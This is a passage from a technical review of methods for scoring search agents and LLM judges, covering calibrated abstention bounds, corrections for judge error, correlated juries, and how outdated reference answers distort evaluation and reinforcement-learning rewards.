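U is 0.06 when p is 0.99 and 0.61 when p is 0.7, and it peaks at 0.69 when p is 0.5. The search is much simpler than SAGE's, with no query writing, summaries or reflection, so it also avoids most of the cost of SAGE's ten model calls.

The two thresholds come from a calibration set, which is a set of answers already labelled correct or incorrect. For each possible pair of thresholds, the program counts the verdicts the evaluator would keep, m, and how many of them are wrong, w. The observed error rate is w/m, but this could be low by luck. The program therefore calculates a Clopper–Pearson upper bound, B, which is the error rate at which w or fewer errors would have only a 5% chance:

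Σ (from i = 0 to w) C(m, i) Bⁱ (1 − B)^(m − i) = 0.05

Here C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i verdicts out of m. Among the pairs with B no higher than the target error rate, the program picks the one that keeps the most verdicts.

#### A small example

Suppose the calibration set has 200 answers, the target is 20%, and there are only three pairs of thresholds to choose from:

| Thresholds | Verdicts kept | Errors | Observed error | Upper bound | Bound corrected for three pairs |
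|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 150 | 27 | 18% | 24% | 26% |
| Medium | 100 | 12 | 12% | 19% | 21% |
| Strict | 50 | 3 | 6% | 15% | 18% |

With the medium pair, the evaluator might make 12 errors in 100 verdicts: 4 among the 40 closed-book verdicts it keeps and 8 among the 60 it reaches after a search.

The loose pair has an observed error rate below 20%, but the upper bound on that rate is 24%, so the program rejects it. The medium pair passes and keeps more verdicts than the strict one, so the program chooses it. The evaluator then gives a verdict on half of the answers, a share called its coverage.

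The 95% confidence applies to a pair fixed in advance, but the program tried three pairs and picked the best. The more pairs it tries, the more likely one is to pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the allowed 5% chance of error by the number of pairs, which leaves 1.7% for each. The medium pair then fails, and coverage falls from 50% to 25%.

The real search is much larger, with up to a million pairs for each calibration set of 1,000 answers. With Qwen3-8B as both candidate and judge, the correction reduced coverage at a 20% target from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. On TriviaQA, coverage fell only from 100% to 93%.

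Badshah and colleagues use the uncorrected thresholds for their main results, arguing that the correction is far too strict because neighbouring thresholds keep almost the same verdicts. This is reasonable, and a better correction could probably achieve coverage well above 5%. But the formal guarantee covers only the corrected version. The support for the uncorrected version is experimental: over 100 random splits of the data, its average error rate stayed at or below the target in every setup. An average does not show how often a single split exceeded the target, which is what the guarantee is about.

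### How many answers get a verdict?

The table shows the uncorrected coverage for Qwen3-8B as both candidate and judge. PopQA replaces AmbigQA and FreshQA here. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | No search, 20% target | With search, 5% target | 10% target | 15% target | 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59 | 12 | 63 | 91 | 100 |
| NQ-Open | 7 | 0 | 2 | 24 | 82 |
| PopQA | 3 | 0 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
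| HotpotQA | 5 | 0 | 4 | 49 | 74 |

The rise from 7% to 82% on NQ-Open is impressive, but the 20% error target is lenient. With search, the judge was wrong on about 21% of NQ-Open answers, so it had to drop only its least certain verdicts to reach the target. On TriviaQA, it was wrong on 16% and needed to drop none. At a 10% target, it could mark almost nothing on NQ-Open or HotpotQA. An evaluator that is wrong on about one answer in five is not much help in comparing two models whose scores differ by a few points.

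The paper also overstates how much the search results contribute. In one control test, the judge received the search-step prompt without any search results. Coverage on HotpotQA at a 20% target was still 57%, compared with 5% for the closed-book judge and 74% with real results. The paper's text puts coverage without search at no more than 7%, which does not account for this control. Perhaps the judge confidently rejected most answers when it saw no evidence for them, and many of those answers were wrong. On TriviaQA, the corresponding figures were 59%, 83% and 100%. The paper does not report this control for NQ-Open.

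Coverage also depends on the candidate model. When the same judge marked answers from Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model, it covered only 47% of the NQ-Open answers. The judge gives verdicts on the answers that are easy for it to mark, and these differ between models. The share of correct answers among those with verdicts is therefore a poor estimate of a model's accuracy and could rank two models in the wrong order.

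### The bound depends on the labels

In this study, an "error" is a verdict that disagrees with a label derived from reference answers. The researchers produced the labels in three ways: with EM, token F1 at a cut-off of 0.5, and Qwen2.5-7B as a reference-based judge. The main results use the Qwen2.5-7B labels. The table shows coverage at a 20% target when Qwen3-14B judged answers from Qwen3-8B.

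| Benchmark | EM labels | Token F1 labels | Model-judged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| NQ-Open | 11% | 0% | 81% |
| PopQA | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 57% | 47% | 86% |

All three columns use the same evaluator, answers and search results, so coverage on NQ-Open is 0%, 11% or 81% depending only on how the researchers labelled the answers. EM labels many correct answers as incorrect, so a judge that accepts them seems to make more errors and has to abstain more often. The error rate stayed below the target with all three kinds of label, but each rate measured disagreement with a different standard.

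Outdated references therefore pass straight through the guarantee. If the label says "China" is correct, an evaluator that accepts "India" is making an error according to the calibration set, and one that accepts "China" is right. A simple limit shows how much this can matter:

true error rate ≤ disagreement with labels + share of labels that are wrong

All three rates are for the verdicts the evaluator keeps. If it disagrees with 20% of the labels and 10% of the labels are wrong, the true error rate could be from 10% to 30%.

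Outdated labels could also make the evaluator search less. If its closed-book verdicts are confident but based on outdated facts, they will match outdated references, and calibration will treat them as reliable. The evaluator may then accept outdated answers without searching.

The guarantee depends on good labels and also assumes that new answers resemble the calibration answers. Badshah and colleagues say that a new task, candidate or judge requires a new calibration. They also say that the guarantee depends on the search results used for calibration, although their three-month test suggests that this dependence matters little for stable facts. For facts that change, a safe calibration set would contain recent questions, with labels from people who checked each answer as of a stated date.

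### Correcting the overall score

Researchers often want a model's overall accuracy rather than a reliable verdict on each answer. If they know how often the evaluator makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the measured accuracy without knowing which verdicts are wrong. The method comes from medical testing, where it corrects estimates of how many people have a disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges.

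Let θ be the candidate's true accuracy and a the share of its answers that the evaluator accepts. Let s be the share of right answers that it accepts and r the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The evaluator accepts some right answers and some wrong ones, so:

a = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − r)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

θ = (a + r − 1) / (s + r − 1)

If the evaluator accepts 95% of right answers, rejects 80% of wrong ones, and accepts 70% of answers overall, the corrected accuracy is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.75, or 67%. For example, if 200 of 300 answers are right, the evaluator accepts 190 of them and 20 of the 100 wrong ones, for a total of 210, or 70%.

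With these error rates, the raw score is too high for models with a true accuracy below 80% and too low for models above 80%. Differences between models also look smaller than they are. Two models with true accuracies of 60% and 90% would score 65% and 87.5%.

#### The correction has a cost

The error rates s and r are estimated from answers that people have marked, so the correction adds uncertainty. The raw score of 70% on 300 answers has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. If people marked 100 answers right and 100 wrong, the corrected score of 67% has a margin of about 9 points.

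With the same human work, researchers could have marked a random 200 of the candidate's answers without the evaluator and got a smaller margin, about 6.5 points. In this example, the correction becomes worthwhile only with more than about 900 automatically marked answers. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat using the human labels directly, although the correction worked better on an easier benchmark.

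#### Error rates do not always carry over

The formula still works if the new answers contain a different share of right ones, as long as the evaluator's error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated GPT-5.4's error rates from 164 pairs of review comments, used them to correct results for 65,704 pairs, and listed the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation.

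Applying error rates measured on stable questions to facts that change is risky, because old web pages support outdated answers. Suppose the evaluator accepts 95% of correct answers to both stable and recent questions, but rejects 80% of wrong answers to stable questions and only 60% to recent ones. If it accepts 70% of all answers to recent questions, the share that are actually correct is (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1), or 55%. Researchers who used the error rates from the stable questions would report 67%.

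A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it marks. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but with Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma's raw score was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's. A correction that assumed the same judge error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points.

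The correction made the result worse because the judge was much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. The value s + r − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. The formula divides by this value, so a mistake in the error rates has a larger effect when the judge is poor. A different correction, based on labelled answers from each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points.

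The same thing could happen if a search-based evaluator shares a search service, and so the same misleading pages, with only one of the candidates. Researchers should therefore measure error rates separately for each candidate, on recent questions like those in the test. They also need people to check the facts, because if the labels come from outdated references, the corrected score will estimate agreement with those references.

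### Judges that agree and are wrong

Another way to look for errors is to use several judges and trust the verdicts they agree on. This works well only if the judges make different mistakes. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) tested this with three small language models judging short claims. They took true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, and made false versions by changing a number or a name.

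They then compared how often all three judges accepted a false claim with how often this would happen if the judges' errors were independent. The figures cover false claims that GPT-4o had identified.

| Change | False claims | Accepted by all three | Expected if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 214 | 15.9% | 5.1% | 3.13 |
| Name | 286 | 3.1% | 0.2% | 18.13 |

The ratio of 18 is large because the expected rate was tiny. Changed numbers were the bigger problem in practice, since the judges unanimously accepted about one in six of them. Larger judges did not solve the problem. Of 190 false scientific claims, the three small models unanimously accepted 10, while a panel of three larger models accepted 21.

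In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth only about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, even when they all agreed.

JuryProbe first measures how often the judges on a panel make the same mistakes on a labelled set of claims. If they do so too often, the same judges recheck every claim the majority accepted, this time with a trusted reference text. On new claims with changed numbers, this reduced the share of false claims accepted from 43% to zero. The panel still accepted only 58% of the true claims, because the judges don't recheck rejected claims.

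These references were close to ideal because each directly contradicted the false claim. Zhou and Lin also tried a deliberately weak search method on the scientific claims. The panel accepted fewer false claims, down from 21% to about 2%, but also fewer true ones, down from 60% to about 30%. Poor search results would therefore make a candidate's score too low.

JuryProbe has no formal guarantee, and its assessment of a panel can go out of date. In one test, the panel looked safe on a set of easy claims, but it accepted 43% of the claims with changed numbers that later replaced the false ones. A fresh check with new labels detected the problem in all ten repetitions, so Zhou and Lin recommend repeating the check regularly.

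The study did not include facts that change over time, but judges are likely to share mistakes on those too. Three judges trained before June 2023 could all agree that Hernández threw the most recent perfect game. Giving each judge its own search would help, though less if they all used the same search service.

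## Which method do current evaluations use, and what follows from the choice?

A search agent is a language model that writes its own search queries, reads the results and then answers. Researchers still often score these agents with EM and token F1, even though the agents can look up facts that changed after the reference answers were written. Liu and colleagues used both measures to test their agent, PiCA, on seven benchmarks, including NQ, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared four training methods by EM alone. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, 2026) used token F1 as its main measure and EM as its second.

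EM can also affect how an agent behaves during a test. Diehl and Lim compared their method with Reflexion, which can try a question up to five times. In one version, a controller ended the attempts once an answer matched the reference exactly. An agent that gave a right answer in different words therefore had to try again, and if no attempt matched, the last answer counted. Reflexion averaged 12.41 model calls per question, compared with 4.85 for Diehl and Lim's method. Some of the extra calls may have come from EM rejecting right answers.

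### String comparison as a training reward

Exact match (EM) and F1 also influence what agents learn. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the steps in attempts that earn high rewards more likely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists EM as the reward for Search-R1, a widely used search agent, and token F1 as the reward for ReSearcher, another agent.

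Newer work uses both string matching and grading by a language model. *SEEDS* (2026) uses exact match (EM) as its main reward and trains on 79,168 questions from NQ and 90,447 from HotpotQA. PiCA and *SAAS* (2026) use token F1. *LexiHorizon* (2026) has a language model grade each answer on a five-step scale from 0 to 1.

Cost is a good reason to use string comparison. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SearchGym* that in one pass through 30,000 training questions, with eight attempts per question and three searches per attempt, the agent would make 720,000 searches, costing over $500. Marking the 240,000 attempts would add about $1,000 with SAGE at its 2026 price, but almost nothing with EM.

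### What an outdated reference teaches

Several of these studies train with GRPO, a method that compares a group of attempts at the same question. It calculates an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. Suppose the question is who threw the last perfect game, and the stored reference is still Félix Hernández. The current answer, Domingo Germán, gets an EM of 0. With eight attempts, the advantages are:

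| Answers in the group | Advantage of "Hernández" | Advantage of "Germán" |
|---|---|---|
| 7 Hernández, 1 Germán | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 5 Hernández, 3 Germán | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 1 Hernández, 7 Germán | +2.65 | −0.38 |

In every row, training penalises the model for giving the current answer, and the penalty per attempt is largest when only one of the eight attempts gives that answer. If all eight attempts give the same answer, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. In Search-R1, everything the model writes during an attempt gets the same advantage, so training also discourages the query that found the newer page.

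Extra rewards for good searching can make this worse. For NQ questions, SEEDS labels a page as good if it contains the reference answer and deducts points for opening bad pages. A page that names only Germán would presumably count as bad. SAAS deducts points for unnecessary searches. If an outdated answer from memory matches an outdated reference, the search that would have corrected it can count as unnecessary.

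*LOONGREFLECT* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to abandon unreliable lines of search, partly by rewarding the final outcome. If the reference answer used to mark that outcome is outdated, the agent could learn to abandon the line of search that found the current fact.

Using a language model to grade the answers does not solve the problem if the model follows the same reference. In one prompt, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tells the judge not to challenge the reference answer.

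#### How many training questions are affected?

An audit in the SearchGym paper found faults in 20.64% of Search-R1's training data. The most common fault was time sensitivity, which affected 12.75% of the data. This fits the earlier estimates for the data's two sources, NQ and HotpotQA. If about a third of the time-sensitive references are outdated, as the corrected drift scores suggest, training rewards an old answer on roughly 4% of the questions.

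The age of the search collection also matters. Search-R1 and PiCA search a copy of Wikipedia from 2018, which is about as old as the NQ references. An agent can't find Germán's 2023 game there, so it can give the current answer only from memory. Training then teaches it to answer as if it were 2018, which is at least consistent with the pages it reads. The conflict is sharper when an agent searches today's web but is still rewarded for matching old references.

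#### Has anyone measured the damage?

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of outdated references on training. SearchGym comes closest, reporting that Search-R1's reward became unstable and collapsed after about 160 training steps, while SearchGym's own agent improved steadily. The paper attributes the collapse to faulty training data, including outdated information.

Their comparison does not establish this, because SearchGym also used different questions, a different search collection and a different reward. Their results also suggest that the training algorithm matters a great deal. With the same base model, Search-R1 averaged 52.6% across seven benchmarks when trained with the PPO algorithm and 39.7% with GRPO. Zhao and colleagues summarise work by other researchers, who attribute such collapses to the training algorithm or to repetitive outputs.

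SearchGym avoids outdated references by using about 3,600 pages about fictional people and places, with over 41,000 questions whose answers never change. This makes the reward reliable, but an agent trained only on such pages gets little practice in telling outdated facts from current ones.

Zhao and colleagues isolated a related fault. The 2018 Wikipedia collection lacked the necessary evidence for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. The model trained with Search-R1's method still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, presumably from memory. It answered 831 correctly on every attempt, so those questions taught it nothing. The other 866 received both right and wrong answers, so they affected training even though the search could not have found the evidence.

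Training with the missing pages added to the collection raised EM by 2 to 6 points, more than the difference between training methods. Removing the affected questions instead brought the two collections' results within about one point of each other. This is good evidence that the missing pages caused the loss.

Researchers could test the effect of outdated references in the same way. They would train one model twice on the same questions, once with the original references and once with current ones, and then test both versions on changed and stable facts. Outdated references affect fewer questions than missing pages did, so the average loss might be smaller. But training with them rewards wrong answers, which could do more harm per question.

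### Evaluations that mix the methods

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that a judge must be able to look for evidence when neither the material it receives nor its own knowledge is enough to check a fact. Some recent evaluations partly allow this, while others let the judge consider evidence the candidate has found.

#### Letting evidence override the reference

In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven existing benchmarks under common conditions. One of them, BFCL Web Search, contains questions that require searching. The judge compares the candidate's answer with the expected one and normally gives 0 if the names, dates or places differ. The prompt makes an exception if the candidate's search logs contain "strong, recent evidence" that the expected answer is outdated.

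This rule is sensible, but the last step of the same prompt contradicts it by requiring a score of 0 whenever the answer disagrees with the expected one. The judge also runs no searches, so it sees only the evidence that the candidate found. A recently dated but wrong page could lead it to reject a correct reference.

Zhu and colleagues also compared live searching with a fixed set of stored pages. On BFCL Web Search, Qwen3-30B scored 24.5% with live search and 59.0% with stored pages, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 71.0% and 78.5%. The stored pages came from the benchmark's own reference sources, and people had checked them. Stored pages make the test easier to repeat, but the candidate is unlikely to find evidence in them that a reference answer is outdated, so the exception would rarely apply.

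#### Checking claims without a reference

*DailyReport* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses search as the main check. Agents write long reports for 150 tasks based on popular topics from social media. The evaluator extracts the factual claims, writes search queries for each one, reads web pages and decides whether the claim is correct. The factuality score for a part of the report is the share of its claims judged correct. GPT-5.4 with search tools had the best overall factuality score, 83.5%.

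The evaluator, Gemini 3 Flash, was right in 94.2% of manual spot checks of factuality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right slightly more often, at 94.5%, but cost $2.53 on average, compared with $0.45 for Gemini. The spot checks may overstate accuracy, because people who can see a verdict may look less hard for evidence against it. The evaluator treats the pages cited in a report as key sources, so it can easily rely on the same wrong page as the agent that wrote the report.

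Over three runs per system, the standard deviation of the factuality score was 0.2 points for GPT-5.4, 1.0 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A difference of two or three points between systems could therefore sometimes be noise.

#### The same judge with and without tools

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools make a judge more accurate. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 recorded attempts by AI agents, of which 61 tasks and 183 attempts involve search. "Deep" tasks require several steps of research, and "wide" tasks require a large amount of information. The answers came from the research agents of Google, xAI and Perplexity.

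People labelled the answers to the deep tasks, and six language models labelled the answers to the wide tasks by majority vote. The scores below are F1 percentages for the judges' verdicts, not token F1. Shi and colleagues gave tools to only two of the 13 judges to save money.

| Judge | Wide, no tools | Wide, with tools | Deep, no tools | Deep, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 60.8 | 65.9 | 68.4 | 75.7 |
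| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.7 | 72.5 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.7 | not tested | 81.3 | not tested |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.7 | not tested | 81.3 | not tested |

Tools improved both judges on both kinds of task, by 5 to 19 points. But on search tasks, the best judges without tools did about as well as DeepSeek with them. The paper's claim that judges with tools beat the leading judges without them is true of DeepSeek's average across all tasks, including office software and databases, but not of its score on search alone.

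Careless judges may also score well on deep tasks. Eight of the 13 judges without tools scored between 80% and 82%, and a judge that accepted everything would score 81% if 68% of the items were correct. Many judges may therefore have accepted nearly every item, which would make DeepSeek's 82.1% less impressive too.

More reasoning helped GPT-5 mini at least as much as tools did on AJ-Bench's wide tasks. With tools, its score rose from 65.9% at the lowest reasoning setting to 74.5% at the highest, though these figures are rough because there were only 27 wide attempts. Shi and colleagues left out highly time-sensitive tasks to make the benchmark repeatable, so it can't show how much search helps a judge when facts change quickly.

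### Choosing a method for each kind of question

The table compares the main options with a combined procedure, in which a search checks dated references and people review the conflicts. It leaves out closed-book judges because they accept too many wrong answers.

| Method | What it measures | Cost | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM and token F1 | Agreement with the reference's wording | Almost nothing | Same score every time |
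| Reference-based judge | Mostly agreement with the reference's meaning | One model call per answer | High if the model stays the same |
| Search-based evaluator | Agreement with the evidence found that day | About $0.004 per short answer for SAGE | Lower, as facts and search results change |
| Combined procedure | Truth at a stated date, as far as search and people can establish it | One model call per answer, plus shared checks of the references | High until the next check |

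The typical error depends on the kind of question:

| Kind of question | EM and token F1 | Reference-based judge | Search-based evaluator | Combined procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: where was Henry VIII born? | Rejects other wordings | Rejects right answers missing from the list | Misreads the evidence | Can still miss a valid answer |
| Slowly changing: which country has the most people? | Accepts the old answer after a change | Usually does the same | Trusts an old page | Misses a change since the last check |
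| Fast-changing: when is the next episode? | Reference soon expires | Reference soon expires | Uses the wrong page or date | Reference can expire between checks |
| Disputed: who first used wireless telegraphy? | Accepts only the listed side | Usually does the same | Picks one side | Reviewers may disagree |

A reference-based judge with a complete list of answers is usually enough for questions whose answers don't change. If the answers change slowly, the references need dates and regular checks.

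When the answer to a question changes quickly, the evaluator must search close to the time of the answer and know which date to use. Putting dates on the pages may not be enough. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that outdated documents made models abandon correct answers and that dates alone did little to prevent this, but stating whether a document still applied did influence the answers. A note such as "this page describes the record before June 2023" could therefore help an evaluator, although the study tested models on answering questions rather than marking answers.

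Disputed questions are difficult even when the judge may return a verdict of "conflicting". In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. In most cases where a judge chose one side although the correct label was "conflicting", its own list contained evidence for the other side. The rates were lower for two open models, at 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. A simple program could catch many of these errors by sending any answer that lists evidence on both sides to a person.

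#### A combined procedure

The following procedure would use search to check the references, so that one check serves every candidate model:

1. **Store a date with each reference.** FreshQA's regular revisions show that this is practical.
2. **Search for the current answer to each question that could have changed, without showing the evaluator any candidate's answer.** Jiang and colleagues have tested a search of this kind.
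3. **Have a person settle each conflict between the search and the reference.** The person should record the sources and keep the old answer with its dates. Researchers have used human review to settle disputed verdicts, but apparently not as a regular step in keeping fast-changing references current.
4. **Mark all the candidates against the revised references.** The judge should treat them as correct for the stated date and not rely on its own memory. Stronger judges did this fairly well in tests with swapped references, though not perfectly.
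5. **Search again for answers that the judge rejects, and send any that the evidence supports to a person.** Feng and colleagues tested the search part on mostly stable questions. A person should make the final decision, because their evaluator also let in more wrong answers.

Human review need not cost much. Of 1,000 NQ questions, about 100 to 180 are probably time-sensitive. If a third of those references are outdated and the search is wrong about a tenth of the time, as in Jiang and colleagues' check, people would need to settle roughly 40 to 75 conflicts in step 3. At the $0.75 per answer that Badshah and colleagues assumed, this would cost $30 to $56, or several times that if the facts are slow to look up. Step 5 would add reviews for each candidate.

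Researchers have tested most of the parts separately, but no published study appears to have tested the whole procedure on fast-changing questions. Letting the grader abstain could further reduce wrong verdicts, but calibrating when it abstains would require the same current, human-checked labels.
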